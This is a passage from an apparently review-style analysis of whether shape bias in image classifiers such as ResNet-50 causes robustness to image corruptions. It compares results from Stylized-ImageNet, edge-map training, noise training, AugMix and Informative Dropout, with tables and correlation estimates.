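The SIN-only network does better than the standard one on ten corruptions, though by less than half a point on two of them (fog and frost). It does worse on five, some by a wide margin, and its average is slightly worse. The laboratory test probably makes the network look more robust than it is, because that test has only 16 broad categories. Confusing two breeds of dog doesn't count as an error there, but it does on ImageNet-C, which has 1,000 classes.

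### Does the most shape-biased network win?

Geirhos and colleagues reported cue-conflict scores for only two of the four networks, the standard one and the SIN-only one. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) give shape-bias figures for all four in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. The next table shows those figures beside the 2019 results. Its last column is a score for object detection, which means finding each object in a picture and drawing a box around it.

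| Training | Shape bias | ImageNet top-1 accuracy | Mean corruption error | Detection (mAP50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet only | 21.4% | 76.13% | 76.7 | 70.7 |
| SIN only | 81.4% | 60.18% | 77.3 | 70.6 |
| SIN and ImageNet | 34.7% | 74.59% | 69.3 | 74.0 |
| Both, then ImageNet (Shape-ResNet) | 20.5% | 76.72% | 73.8 | 75.1 |

The most shape-biased network has the highest corruption error of the four, and the most robust has a shape bias of 34.7%, so it still clearly favours texture. Despite its name, Shape-ResNet is the least shape-biased, yet its corruption error is 2.9 points below the standard network's, so a higher score on the cue-conflict test can't explain that gain. Spearman's rank correlation between shape bias and robustness to corruption is −0.4 across the four networks. That is too few to establish a negative trend, but the results don't show a positive one.

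Some of the figures support the claim. Among the three networks that trained on ordinary photographs, the one with the highest shape bias is also the most robust, and fine-tuning it on ImageNet lowered its shape bias and removed more than half of its robustness gain. The two-cue model in the previous section may explain this, since a moderate shift towards shape helped in that model while complete reliance on shape hurt. Geirhos and colleagues' data can't distinguish this explanation from a simpler one, that fine-tuning made the network forget the varied styles it had seen.

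On clean photographs, the SIN-only network makes about 92% as many errors as AlexNet (39.8% against 43.5%), while the standard ResNet-50 makes 55% as many. On corrupted photographs, the SIN-only network and the standard ResNet-50 are almost level, so corruption lowers the SIN-only network's accuracy much less. Someone who defines robustness as a small loss relative to clean accuracy could fairly call it the more robust of the two. But it classifies no more corrupted images correctly than the standard network, and far fewer clean ones. The joint network is the clearest success because its accuracy on clean photographs is only 1.5 points below the standard network's and it makes fewer errors on corrupted ones.

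The results for object detection are similar. The researchers used each network as the image-processing part of Faster R-CNN, a standard detector, and trained the detector on Pascal VOC 2007, a set of photographs with boxes marked around the objects. The score, mAP50, averages precision over object classes and accepts a predicted box if the area it shares with the true box is at least half the total area the two cover. Geirhos and colleagues expected shape bias to help because the true boxes follow the outlines of objects. But the 81% shape-biased network scored 70.6, 0.1 points below the standard network, and Shape-ResNet scored highest, at 75.1. The rank correlation between score and shape bias is −0.8, and one random ordering in six would produce a value at least that low.

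The best defence of the original interpretation is that shape bias describes a network's decisions, and a network may hold shape information that its decisions barely use. A detector replaces the final layer and could use that information. Kirichenko and colleagues showed that this can happen with a different pair of cues. They trained an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 to tell waterbirds from landbirds on pictures in which 95% of the birds had a matching background. Accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background was 73.8%. When they replaced the scenery with plain grey, worst-case accuracy rose to 93.7%, so the network had learned to recognise the birds but the background had been swaying its decisions. Retraining only the last layer, on pictures where background and bird were unrelated, fixed most of the problem. They report that the same approach reduces reliance on texture in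 ImageNet networks.

Shape-ResNet may have kept some shape features in this way, but the 2019 paper includes no test of it. If robustness depends on shape information that the cue-conflict score misses, then raising the score isn't what made the networks robust, and the score is a poor guide to which networks will be robust.

### The causal claim and what the design left open

The second half of the paper's title is "increasing shape bias improves accuracy and robustness". In the introduction, Geirhos and colleagues call networks with a higher shape bias "inherently more robust to many different image distortions", and in the discussion they attribute this to the stability of object shape, which is a causal claim. They also suggest that SIN may be "a useful data augmentation on ImageNet", a more modest claim that fits their tables better.

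The paper's claim about accuracy is weaker than its claim about robustness. Training on SIN alone lowered top-1 accuracy by 16 points, and joint training on SIN and ImageNet lowered it by 1.5. Only Shape-ResNet was more accurate than the standard network, by 0.59 points, and its shape bias is no higher than the standard network's.

The experiment changed more than shape bias. It also increased the variety of styles in the training images, a confound that Mummadi and colleagues pointed out. Joint training doubled the number of distinct training images, because it used two versions of every photograph. The 2019 design included no network that was trained on equally varied images without becoming more shape-biased.

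The networks also differed in how much training they received. The baseline was a pretrained ResNet-50 with no further training. The joint network started from ImageNet weights and trained for 45 epochs on a double-sized set, which is as many images as 90 ordinary epochs. Shape-ResNet then had another 60 epochs. A fairer baseline would have been a ResNet-50 trained for equally long on ordinary photographs. Extra training seems unlikely to account for the 7.4-point fall in corruption error, but it could easily account for the 0.59-point gain in accuracy.

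The tables also give a single figure for each recipe, with no measure of how much it would vary between training runs. Kalischek and colleagues (2023) argue in *BiasBed* that this matters a great deal in research on texture bias. They found that training against texture bias causes large fluctuations in accuracy, and that researchers had ignored the problem of how to choose which version of a trained model to report. Together, they suggest, these may have led to overly optimistic conclusions. Their criticism casts more doubt on small differences, such as the tenth of a point between two detection scores, than on the large gains on noise.

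### Repeating the recipe

In *Increasing Shape Bias in ImageNet-Trained Networks Using Transfer Learning and Domain-Adversarial Methods*, Brochu (2019) repeated the method on four smaller datasets: polyhedral dice, cats and dogs, 120 dog breeds, and 101 kinds of food. He used the original stylising code and the same paintings, and started from two ImageNet-trained networks, ResNet-34 and the much smaller SqueezeNet. His ResNet-34 results follow, with top-5 accuracy given for dog breeds and food.

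| Dataset | Trained on photographs: accuracy on photographs | Trained on photographs: accuracy on stylised images | Trained on both: accuracy on photographs | Trained on both: accuracy on stylised images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dice | 99.94% | 50.65% | 99.97% | 99.76% |
| Cats and dogs | 99.15% | 87.42% | 99.07% | 96.44% |
| Dog breeds | 94.58% | 34.52% | 92.63% | 75.70% |
| Food | 92.90% | 18.16% | 89.73% | 73.31% |

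Joint training made the networks far better at classifying stylised images but gave no clear gain on ordinary photographs, and it lowered the ResNet-34's accuracy on food images by three points. Brochu acknowledged that he had not fully replicated the original result. He suggested that some tasks may depend on texture or colour, which is plausible for distinguishing types of soup.

He also tried to increase shape reliance further with domain-adversarial training. This method adds a second classifier, trained to distinguish photographs from stylised copies, and reverses the training signal it sends back so that the shared layers learn features that don't distinguish the two. Accuracy on stylised images was 1.92 points higher than with plain joint training for dog breeds and 0.56 higher for food, but 0.34 lower for cats and dogs and almost unchanged for dice.

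Brochu concluded that the method increases robustness and shape bias, but his experiments do not fully support this. He ran no cue-conflict test, and his only robustness test used images stylised in the same way as the training set. His results show that networks can learn to handle styles they train on, but the interesting claim in 2019 was about robustness to distortions absent from training.

Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, did test unseen distortions. Several of them had also worked on the original paper. They applied ImageNet-C's 15 corruptions to three detection datasets: Pascal VOC, COCO (everyday scenes) and Cityscapes (street scenes). They trained Faster R-CNN on the original pictures, on stylised copies, or on both. The scores below are average precision, where higher is better, and the scores on corrupted images are means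 over all corruptions and severities. COCO and Cityscapes use a stricter version that averages over several overlap thresholds, so their scores are lower.

| Training images | Pascal, clean | Pascal, corrupted | COCO, clean | COCO, corrupted | Cityscapes, clean | Cityscapes, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80.5 | 48.6 | 36.3 | 18.2 | 36.4 | 12.2 |
| Stylised | 68.0 | 50.0 | 21.5 | 14.1 | 28.5 | 14.7 |
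| Both | 80.4 | 56.2 | 34.6 | 20.4 | 36.3 | 17.2 |

Training on both the ordinary and stylised versions of the images gave the best score on corrupted images for every dataset, 41% above the standard detector's on Cityscapes, with little loss on clean images. Training on stylised images alone gave the smallest proportional drop from clean to corrupted images, but on COCO it did worse than ordinary training even on corrupted images. The benefit of adding stylised images to ordinary training therefore extends from classification to detection, as does the weakness of using stylised images alone.

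Michaelis and colleagues also tested the four 2019 networks inside detectors trained only on clean, unstylised pictures. On corrupted Pascal images, the joint network scored highest at 50.6, compared with 48.2 for the SIN-only network and 45.7 for the standard one. On corrupted COCO images, scores ranged from 15.3 for the SIN-only network to 16.2 for Shape-ResNet. Again, the SIN-only network, the most shape-biased of the four, did not score highest on either dataset. Stylising the detector's own training images helped more than using a network previously trained on stylised images.

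They described stylising as "a simple data augmentation trick" and didn't measure the shape bias of any detector, so their results are evidence about whether the recipe works and much less about why. They tested real weather with BDD100k, a set of driving videos. A detector trained only on clear-weather images scored 27.8 in clear conditions, 27.6 in rain and 23.6 in snow. Adding stylised copies raised the rain score to 28.0 and the snow score to 24.2. In a similar comparison, it raised a daytime detector's night-time score from 21.5 to 22.5. These gains are small, and the rain test is mild because many pictures labelled rainy show only wet roads.

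Fog made a bigger difference. Foggy Cityscapes adds realistic synthetic fog to the street scenes at three densities. The standard detector's score fell from 36.4 on clear images to 18.7 in the thickest fog, while the detector trained on both kinds of image fell only to 26.2. The one trained on stylised images alone fell from 28.5 to 22.5. It trailed the standard detector in the two lighter fogs but beat it in the thickest.

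## Separating the effect of style from the effect of shape

The 2019 experiment had no control network that learned shape from images without varied styles, and none that was trained on varied styles but kept its texture cues. In 2021 Mummadi and colleagues trained both kinds, and several in between, and compared how often each network classified images by shape with how well it classified corrupted images.

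The researchers picked 20 ImageNet classes at random, which gave them 25,784 training photographs, few enough to train many versions of a ResNet-18 on limited hardware. To teach shape without style, they turned each photograph into an edge map. They traced the contours with a pretrained edge-detection network, then set every pixel to black or white. An edge map of a cat keeps the cat's outline and main inner contours but loses its fur and colour.

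The six main networks differ in the images they learned from:

- IN, the baseline, saw only photographs.
- SIN saw photographs repainted in the styles of paintings, as in 2019.
- E saw edge maps, so any advantage over IN should come from learning contours.
- SE saw edge maps repainted in the styles of paintings, which adds variety of style but no natural texture.
- E-SIN saw edge maps first and stylised photographs afterwards, to push reliance on shape as far as possible.
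- SE+IN saw pictures that average a stylised edge map with the original photograph, so the natural texture stays visible under a changing surface.

The researchers trained every network except the baseline in two stages of 75 epochs each. The first stage used only the altered images, and the second mixed them with an equal number of ordinary photographs. For E-SIN, the second stage mixed stylised and ordinary photographs. The researchers froze the first convolutional layer in the second stage because this preserved more of the shape bias. Mixing plain or stylised edge maps with photographs hurt accuracy on photographs, so they gave errors on the edge maps one hundredth of the usual weight. A larger weight would have preserved more shape bias but lowered accuracy.

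All six networks ended up at about 87% accuracy on clean photographs, so differences in overall quality can't explain differences in robustness.

### Shape answers and corruption accuracy

Only 100 of the cue-conflict images have both a shape and a texture from the 20 classes, so the answer counts in the table are out of 100. Mean corruption accuracy is the average accuracy over ImageNet-C's 15 corruptions and five severities. Higher is better, unlike with mean corruption error.

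| Network | Shape answers | Texture answers | Mean corruption accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| IN | 11 | 39 | 64.69% |
| SIN | 34 | 2 | 77.64% |
| E | 46 | 15 | 62.01% |
| SE | 55 | 6 | 71.81% |
| E-SIN | 62 | 5 | 71.55% |
| SE+IN | 22 | 13 | 78.96% |

All four networks trained on style-transferred images were at least 6.9 points more accurate on corrupted images than either network trained without them. The edge-trained network chose the shape four times as often as the baseline but was 2.7 points less accurate. Painting styles onto the edge maps raised accuracy by almost 10 points. E-SIN gave the most shape answers but was 6 points less accurate than SIN, and the most robust network, SE+IN, gave only 22 shape answers.

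Mummadi and colleagues report no clear correlation between shape bias and robustness and give no coefficient, but the table is enough to work one out. Ranking the six networks by shape answers and again by corruption accuracy gives squared rank differences of 1, 4, 9, 1, 9 and 16, in the order of the rows. They add up to 40, so

$$r = 1 - \frac{6 \cdot 40}{6\,(6^2 - 1)} = -0.14$$

With only six networks, a rank correlation has to reach about ±0.9 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, so −0.14 is compatible with a fairly strong positive or negative relationship. The comparisons between pairs of networks are better evidence.

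Another problem is that Mummadi and colleagues counted shape answers, whereas Geirhos and colleagues defined shape bias as the share of shape answers among all shape and texture answers. By that definition, SIN is the most shape-biased of the six at 94% (34 of 36), compared with 75% (46 of 61) for E, and the correlation between shape bias and corruption accuracy becomes 0.26. Someone defending the 2019 interpretation could argue that SIN is robust because it almost never classifies by texture, while E still does so fairly often.

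SE+IN is a problem for that defence because it is slightly more robust than SIN, even though its ratio of 63% is far lower. SE and E-SIN both have ratios above 90% but are about 6 points less robust than SIN. However, every robust network in the table has a higher shape bias than the baseline, so the experiment doesn't include a network that became much more robust without an increase in shape bias. The closest example is the 2019 Shape-ResNet, which gained some robustness with no rise in shape bias.

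The edge-trained network appears to have learned to recognise objects by shape. It was 77.9% accurate on edge maps of the test photographs, against 48.6% for SIN and 18.5% for the baseline, and it often classifies cue-conflict images by their contours. If the stability argument is right, it should also be more accurate than the baseline on corrupted images, but the results were mixed. It was more accurate by 6.5 points on speckle noise and 1.5 points on Gaussian blur, and less accurate by 5.6 points on frost and 7.6 points on pixelated images.

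The researchers suggest that SIN and SE+IN did well because their training images vary a great deal in appearance while staying close to natural photographs. They tested this by changing the proportions in the SE+IN blend. Accuracy on corrupted images fell when either the stylised edge map or the photograph dominated, so the network needed both natural image content and variation in style. This explanation fits the results, although "close to natural photographs" is vague and the paper doesn't measure it.

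### Changing style inside the network

If the benefit comes from variety of style, the paintings themselves may not matter much. Mummadi and colleagues repainted each training photograph in the style of another photograph from the same 20 classes, instead of a painting. Classifiers trained on these images did nearly as well on corrupted images as those trained with paintings. So the benefit doesn't depend on anything peculiar to art, such as brushstrokes that happen to resemble snow. The experiment doesn't separate the effects of style and shape, though, because a photograph repainted this way also loses its own texture.

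Another method changes no images at all. Style randomisation uses the same idea as AdaIN, the method that produced Stylized-ImageNet, but applies it to the network's own feature maps and takes the new statistics from a random number generator instead of a painting:

$$\hat{X}_i = \hat{\sigma}_i\,\frac{X_i - \mu_i}{\sigma_i} + \hat{\mu}_i$$

Here $X_i$ is one feature map, and $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are its mean and standard deviation. The replacements are drawn uniformly, $\hat{\sigma}_i$ from 0.1 to 1 and $\hat{\mu}_i$ from −1 to 1. Each pass uses a new draw, so the style changes while the strongest responses stay in the same places, and the network can't rely on style.

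Style randomisation during training raised the number of shape answers from 63 to 86 for the network trained on photographs and from 155 to 193 for the edge-trained network. These counts are out of the 400 cue-conflict images whose shape belongs to one of the 20 classes. Style blending, an earlier technique that mixes statistics between training images, raised the photograph-trained network's count from 63 to 82.

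### Features the network already had

A further experiment tested whether an ordinary network lacks robust features or just makes little use of them. Most modern networks contain normalisation layers, which rescale each filter's responses, then multiply them by one learned number and add another. These two numbers (the layer's affine parameters) control how strongly each filter's output affects later layers. Mummadi and colleagues took a network trained on photographs, kept its filters fixed, and retrained only these numbers on images with one type of corruption. They then tested the network on the same type of corruption.

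| Test images | Before retuning | After retuning |
|---|---|---|
| Speckle noise | 61.3% | 82.7% |
| Gaussian blur | 43.0% | 77.3% |
| Frost | 66.6% | 81.0% |
| Pixelated | 78.5% | 87.0% |

Retuning the same numbers on stylised photographs instead raised shape answers from 63 to 130 out of 400 and cut texture answers from 39 to 13 out of 100. Full training on stylised images, which also changes the filters, had reached 144 shape answers, so most of the shift towards shape can be achieved without learning new filters.

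Mummadi and colleagues conclude that ordinary networks already learn shape features and corruption-resistant features but give them little weight. Kirichenko and colleagues reach a similar view by retraining only a network's last layer. This view would also explain how shape bias can change a lot without much effect on robustness, because a training method can change the weights on shape features without changing those on corruption-resistant features, or the reverse.

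There are two reasons for caution. The retuned networks trained on the same corruption they later faced, so the gains don't show whether retuning helps against unforeseen damage, and the researchers say they didn't intend the procedure as a practical defence. Scaling and shifting thousands of filter outputs also changes which responses pass through the network's thresholds, so it may build new combinations of features rather than just amplify existing ones.

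### More classes and other architectures

The main comparison used only twenty classes, and a network may be able to tell a pretzel from a trolley bus in ways that wouldn't work for 120 breeds of dog. The paper's appendix repeats the comparison on 200 ImageNet classes. There the baseline gave 90 shape answers out of 880 and had 35.8% corruption accuracy, SIN gave 273 and had 52.4%, and E-SIN gave 337 and had 47.7%. As before, E-SIN relied most on shape and SIN was the most robust.

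The appendix also covers other networks on the 20 classes. Each cell below gives shape answers out of 400, then mean corruption accuracy.

| Architecture | IN | SIN | E | E-SIN | SE+IN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 with batch normalisation | 58; 57.8% | 151; 72.9% | 128; 50.8% | 169; 67.5% | 91; 72.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 65; 58.0% | 141; 78.2% | 164; 52.2% | 209; 72.3% | 102; 78.1% |
| DenseNet-121 | 55; 62.7% | 154; 80.3% | 167; 60.2% | 219; 77.7% | 118; 79.0% |
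| MobileNetV2 | 90; 56.5% | 189; 72.2% | 160; 56.0% | 212; 69.0% | 138; 70.0% |

The rank correlations for each row lie between −0.1 and 0.3. In every row, training on edge maps produced many more shape answers than the baseline but lowered corruption accuracy. The claim that edge training produces more shape reliance than stylised training is less well supported, because edge training gave fewer shape answers in two of the four architectures.

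For DenseNet-121 and MobileNetV2, the paper also tests a network trained first on edge maps and then only on photographs. This is probably the cleanest comparison in the paper, because the network and the baseline both finish training on the same images. Training on edge maps first increased shape reliance in both architectures but left robustness to corruption almost unchanged. In DenseNet-121, shape answers rose from 55 to 164, while corruption accuracy was 62.4%, compared with 62.7% for the baseline. In MobileNetV2, shape answers rose from 90 to 148, while corruption accuracy was 56.6%, compared with 56.5% for the baseline.

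The weak point is the use of edge maps to represent shape. A black-and-white tracing loses the shading that conveys much of an object's three-dimensional form, and it depends on which lines the edge detector keeps. A later paper, *Clarifying Myths About the Relationship Between Shape Bias, Accuracy, and Robustness*, adds that edges carry little meaningful shape information when the object is partly hidden. It also faults Mummadi and colleagues for testing few natural kinds of corruption. That criticism seems mistaken, since their averages cover all of ImageNet-C, including snow and fog. Their results therefore count against the claim that learning to recognise contours makes a network robust to corruption, but they don't rule out that some richer kind of shape knowledge would.

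### Thirty-nine ways of altering the training images

In *Clarifying Myths* (2024), Golpayegani, St-Amant and Bouguila tried 39 ordinary augmentations and measured the shape bias that resulted, rather than building networks with particular amounts of shape bias. The augmentations covered blur, noise, distortion, hidden regions, colour shifts, lighting, weather and geometric changes. For each one, they trained a ResNet-50 for 40 epochs on ImageNet-100, which contains 100 ImageNet classes, together with altered copies of the same photographs.

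They then tested the networks on 17 sets of images that Geirhos and other researchers had assembled to compare people with machines. Five are style sets: sketches, edge-filtered pictures, silhouettes, stylised photographs and cue-conflict images. The other twelve, the noise sets, contain images with digital damage such as noise and blur. As shape bias rose across the networks, accuracy on the style sets usually rose and accuracy on the noise sets fell.

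The result for style is less informative than it looks. The researchers computed shape bias from the cue-conflict images and also counted those images among the five style sets, so a network that follows shape more often will score higher on the cue-conflict set almost by definition. Silhouettes and sketches are also close to the "texture erased" condition of the two-cue model, where extra weight on shape has to help.

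The fall on the noise sets is harder to reconcile with the stability argument. But the evidence for the fall is two second-degree polynomials fitted to the scattered points, and the paper gives no correlation coefficients, so it's hard to judge how much the networks vary around the trend.

The paper also reports that simple geometric changes raised accuracy across the board. These are some of the examples it gives:

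| Augmentation | Ordinary accuracy | Noise sets | Style sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.06% | 42.99% | 28.92% |
| Grid distortion with resizing | 94.92% | 48.67% | 29.33% |
| Rotation | 93.75% | 46.27% | 30.74% |
| Horizontal shift | 92.18% | 46.80% | 33.19% |
| Zoom | 91.01% | 47.16% | 31.66% |

Shifting a photograph sideways preserves both the outline and the fur of a cat, so there is no obvious reason it should teach a network to prefer one to the other. Training with shifted images still added almost 4 points on the noise sets and more than 4 on the style sets. Golpayegani and colleagues think shifting helps because ImageNet objects are usually in the middle of the frame. Darkening the image was the most effective augmentation overall, which they attribute to a narrow range of lighting in ImageNet.

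Some of these gains may come from longer training. Each augmented training set was twice the size of the original, and the baseline trained for the same number of epochs on the original alone, so it processed half as many images during training. The 2019 comparison had the same flaw. Augmentation also doesn't always improve accuracy. The network trained with elastic distortion, which makes the picture look wavy, was 3.5 points less accurate on the shifted images than the baseline.

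### Noise and simple distortions as rivals

If stylising images works because it is a strong augmentation, other strong augmentations should work equally well. Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, tested Gaussian noise, which is about the simplest. They continued training an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 with noise added to half of the images in each batch. Earlier studies had found that training with noise helped little with other corruptions, but Rusak and colleagues found that the strength of the noise matters a great deal. A standard deviation of about 0.5 worked best, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1.

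They also trained a small network to generate the noise that most confused the classifier, and trained the classifier against it at the same time. Their comparison includes *AugMix* (Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues, 2019), which applies short random chains of simple operations, such as rotating the picture or reducing its number of colour levels, to three copies of a photograph. It averages the copies with random weights and blends the result with the original. A further term in the training loss penalises the classifier for giving different answers to different versions of the same photograph. AugMix leaves out operations that overlap with ImageNet-C, such as changes of contrast and brightness.

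| Training of the ResNet-50 | Clean accuracy | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C without its noise corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.1% | 39.2% | 42.3% |
| Stylised and ordinary images (2019) | 74.6% | 45.2% | 46.6% |
| Gaussian noise | 75.9% | 49.4% | 47.1% |
| Learned noise | 76.1% | 50.4% | 47.0% |
| AugMix | 77.5% | 48.3% | 50.4% |
| Learned noise and stylised images | 74.1% | 52.6% | 50.6% |

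The last column is the fairest for judging Gaussian noise training, because ImageNet-C contains Gaussian noise. In that column, noise training beats stylised training by only half a point, so the two are about equally good. Noise training also has 1.3 points more clean accuracy and doesn't require stylising 1.3 million photographs. AugMix beats stylised training by almost 4 points in the same column and is the most accurate on clean images.

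AugMix is more relevant to the shape question than noise is. Its images keep "much of the image semantics and local statistics", so a cat's fur still looks like fur. If stylised training made networks robust by making texture useless, AugMix shouldn't outperform it. In an ablation by Hendrycks and colleagues on CIFAR-10, an ordinary network had a 26.9% error rate on corrupted images. Applying random chains of operations lowered this to 17.0%, and the complete method lowered it to 11.2%, so variety alone accounted for 9.9 points of the 15.7-point improvement.

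Noise training separates the two effects less cleanly, because it may raise shape bias too. Gaussian noise raised the shape bias of Hermann and colleagues' ResNet-50 almost to the level of the 2019 network trained on both stylised and ordinary images. A supporter of the shape explanation could therefore argue that noise and stylising both work by raising shape bias. The edge-map results are better evidence against that argument, because training on edge maps raises shape reliance while adding little variety.

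Stylised images seem to add something that noise lacks, since adding them to learned noise raised accuracy by 3.6 points on the corruptions other than noise. AugMix and stylised images also combine well. Hendrycks and colleagues trained every network from scratch and found a mean corruption error of 80.6 for the ordinary network, 73.3 with stylised training, 68.4 with AugMix and 64.9 with both. On clean photographs, the error rate was 23.9% for the ordinary network, 22.4% with AugMix alone and 25.2% with both.

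Siedel, Regmi and colleagues (2025), in *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness*, measured the overlap more directly. They trained a network on CIFAR-100, a set of tiny photographs in 100 classes, and gave images new painting styles during training, instead of fixing one style per photograph as in 2019. Accuracy on corrupted images was 48.8% with neither augmentation, 62.3% with style transfer, 65.9% with TrivialAugment, which applies randomly selected simple operations, and 70.1% with both. If the two gains were independent, they would add up to about 30 points, but the combined gain was 21.3. So simple distortions also provide a good part of the benefit of stylising, though some of the shortfall may be a ceiling effect, since accuracy on clean images was only 82%.

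Siedel and colleagues still attribute their results to shape. They suggest that style transfer makes the network learn from the outlines of computer-generated training images instead of their flawed textures, but they didn't measure shape bias, so this remains a conjecture.

Variety alone does not explain the benefit of plain augmentation, because variety helps most when it includes something similar to the test corruptions. *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (2021) examines how far the benefit depends on this similarity. It proposes a measure called the minimal sample distance, which is how far apart a trained network represents a typical corrupted image and its closest match in a sample of augmented images. Siedel and colleagues' figures suggest that similarity matters. On TinyImageNet, a set of small images in 200 classes, TrivialAugment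 gained 15 points on the standard corruptions and 6.4 on a second set chosen to be less like them. Their own full method gained 24.6 and 13.7.

### Several styles in one picture

The most recent evidence that separates style from shape comes from networks that label every pixel of a street scene. In *Transferring Styles for Reduced Texture Bias and Improved Robustness in Semantic Segmentation*, Hamscher, Heinert and colleagues (2025) divided each training picture into irregular cells and repainted each cell in the style of a different painting. They controlled the variety of styles within a picture by changing the number of cells. They also trained networks on pictures with the texture smoothed away and the edges preserved, which serve the same purpose here as edge maps did for Mummadi and colleagues.

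The robustness score is a network's average performance on corrupted images as a percentage of its performance on clean ones. For the convolutional network DeepLabV3+, the score rose from 27.1 with ordinary training to 53.9 with 16 styles per picture. Training on smoothed pictures produced the highest shape bias but only a minor gain in robustness. The shape bias was high partly because the test for it also uses smoothed pictures.

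In DeepLabV3+, robustness followed the variety of styles more closely than it followed shape bias. Every fully stylised version of the network gained more than 30 percentage points in shape bias, including the one with a single style per picture, but the single-style version was about as fragile as the ordinary network. Robustness kept rising up to 16 cells, whereas shape bias stopped rising at four.

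In the transformer SegFormer, by contrast, shape bias and robustness were both highest with one or four styles and lower with more. Hamscher and colleagues conclude that shape bias correlates with robustness among networks trained on stylised images. Stylising also lowered performance on clean pictures, which raises a score that divides by clean performance, but the loss was too small to explain its doubling.

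## Other training methods and architectures that raise shape bias

Training on stylised images removes texture cues but also adds variety to the training set, so any gain in robustness may not come from shape bias. Other methods raise shape bias without stylised images. Some hide texture from the network or penalise its use, some change the architecture, and some add a second source of supervision. If shape bias itself produces robustness, these methods should also make networks more robust, and those that raise shape bias most should improve robustness most. Adversarial training and training modelled on children's vision also raise shape bias, but they change so much else that they need separate discussion.

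### Dropping responses to repetitive patches

Ordinary dropout sets randomly chosen responses inside a network to zero during training, so that the network can't depend too heavily on any one of them. In *Informative Dropout for Robust Representation Learning*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) made dropout more likely for responses to patches that resemble their surroundings, reasoning that texture repeats itself while an edge or a corner stands out.

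The method compares each patch $p$ with the 49 patches in the seven-by-seven block around it, itself included, and gives its response a drop weight

$$r \propto e^{-I/T}, \qquad I = -\log \sum_{p'} e^{-\|p-p'\|^2/2h^2}$$

Here $I$ is an estimate of how surprising the patch is given its neighbours, $h$ sets how similar two patches must be to count as alike, and $T$ is a temperature. A patch of plain sky that matches all 49 patches has a sum of 49, while a corner that matches only itself has a sum of about 1. With $T = 1$ the weight is proportional to the sum, so the sky's weight is about 49 times the corner's. Lower temperatures concentrate the dropping on the most repetitive patches, and a very high temperature gives ordinary dropout. The researchers then turned the dropping off and trained the network further on intact images, so any remaining shape bias had to come from its weights.

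Shi and colleagues tested for shape reliance by cutting test images into tiles and shuffling them, rather than with the cue-conflict test. Shuffling destroys an object's layout but keeps the texture inside each tile. With a four-by-four grid, an ordinary network kept 93.0% of its intact-image accuracy and the network trained with Informative Dropout kept 79.9%. Shi and colleagues took the larger loss as a sign of greater shape reliance. The loss does show that the network got less out of local cues, but a network could lose that ability without getting better at recognising shapes. The two tests can also give different results. Kihara, Yasuki and Taki (2026) found in *The Shape of Events* that a ResNet-34 trained on stylised and ordinary images had twice the cue-conflict shape bias of an ordinary one (42.8% against 21.2%), yet its accuracy fell in much the same way on shuffled tiles.

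Shi and colleagues tested robustness by applying 18 types of corruption to Caltech-256, a set of photographs in 256 categories, at the mildest of five severity levels. Neither network had trained on corrupted images. The family averages below are calculated from their figures for each corruption type.

| Corruptions | Ordinary network | Informative Dropout |
|---|---|---|
| Noise (4 types) | 61.3% | 64.7% |
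| Snow, frost and fog | 64.2% | 66.3% |
| Blur (4 types) | 70.6% | 67.5% |
| Others (7 types) | 78.7% | 78.6% |
| All 18 | 70.6% | 71.0% |

The paper reports a gain against most corruptions, and accuracy did rise on 12 of the 18. But losses on blur nearly cancelled the gains on noise, so the average rose by only 0.4 points. Clean accuracy rose from 82.98% to 83.14%. Shi and colleagues attribute the losses to blur distorting shapes, whereas most other corruptions mainly damage texture. The 2019 network trained only on stylised images was also weak against blur.

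Informative Dropout gave much better results when the change was in how objects were depicted. The PACS dataset shows seven categories as photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. For a ResNet-50 trained only on the photographs, Informative Dropout raised accuracy on sketches from 36.7% to 54.3% and on cartoons from 34.3% to 41.4%, but on paintings only from 73.7% to 74.1%. The gain was largest on sketches, as expected from the stability argument.

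Under PGD attacks on CIFAR-10, Informative Dropout raised accuracy from 55.3% to 59.4% at a budget of 1/255 and from 8.0% to 12.4% at 2/255. At 8/255, the network was almost always wrong with or without it.

### How much shape is enough

Shi and colleagues concluded that current CNNs rely too much on texture and need a "sweet spot" between texture and shape. They varied the temperature to produce networks that relied on shape to different degrees, as judged by their errors on shuffled images. They trained these networks on PACS photographs and tested them on the other three styles. As shape reliance increased, accuracy on each style rose and then fell, and the best level of shape reliance differed between styles. A moderate shift towards shape was also best in the two-cue model.

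Shi and colleagues found a further hint that shape alone is not enough when they tested networks on learning new categories from a few examples. On photographs of bird species, Informative Dropout raised accuracy by 3.8 points with five examples per category but only 0.8 with one. They suggested that shape features are robust but less distinctive than texture, so a network needs more examples to use them. Their results on miniature ImageNet images with data augmentation don't fit this explanation well, because the gain was 0.4 points with five examples and 2.9 with one.

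Li, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Shape-Texture Debiased Neural Network Training*, added cue-conflict images to the training set, such as a chimpanzee's shape with a lemon's texture, and trained the network to predict both classes. A network that ignores either cue does badly on this task. They started from an ablation in which a bias toward either shape or texture lowered performance.

For a ResNet-152, they report improvements of 1.2% on ImageNet, 8.3% on ImageNet-C and 5.2% on ImageNet-A, which contains natural photographs selected because they fool classifiers. It is unclear from the abstract whether the ImageNet-C figure refers to accuracy or to mean corruption error. Accuracy also rose by 14.4% under the fast gradient sign method, an attack that changes all the pixels in a single step. This attack is weaker than PGD, so the gain is weak evidence of robustness to stronger attacks.

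These gains came from training that still rewarded the network for recognising texture. Like AugMix's results, they count against the idea that a network has to give up texture to become robust. But they don't show whether shape bias or more varied training images made the difference either. Benarous, Anagnostidis and colleagues (2023) point out in *Harnessing Synthetic Datasets* that the method uses style transfer, as the 2019 study did, so its training images also vary in style. The headline results include no cue-conflict score, so they don't show how much the network's reliance on shape changed.

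### Penalising texture and widening the window

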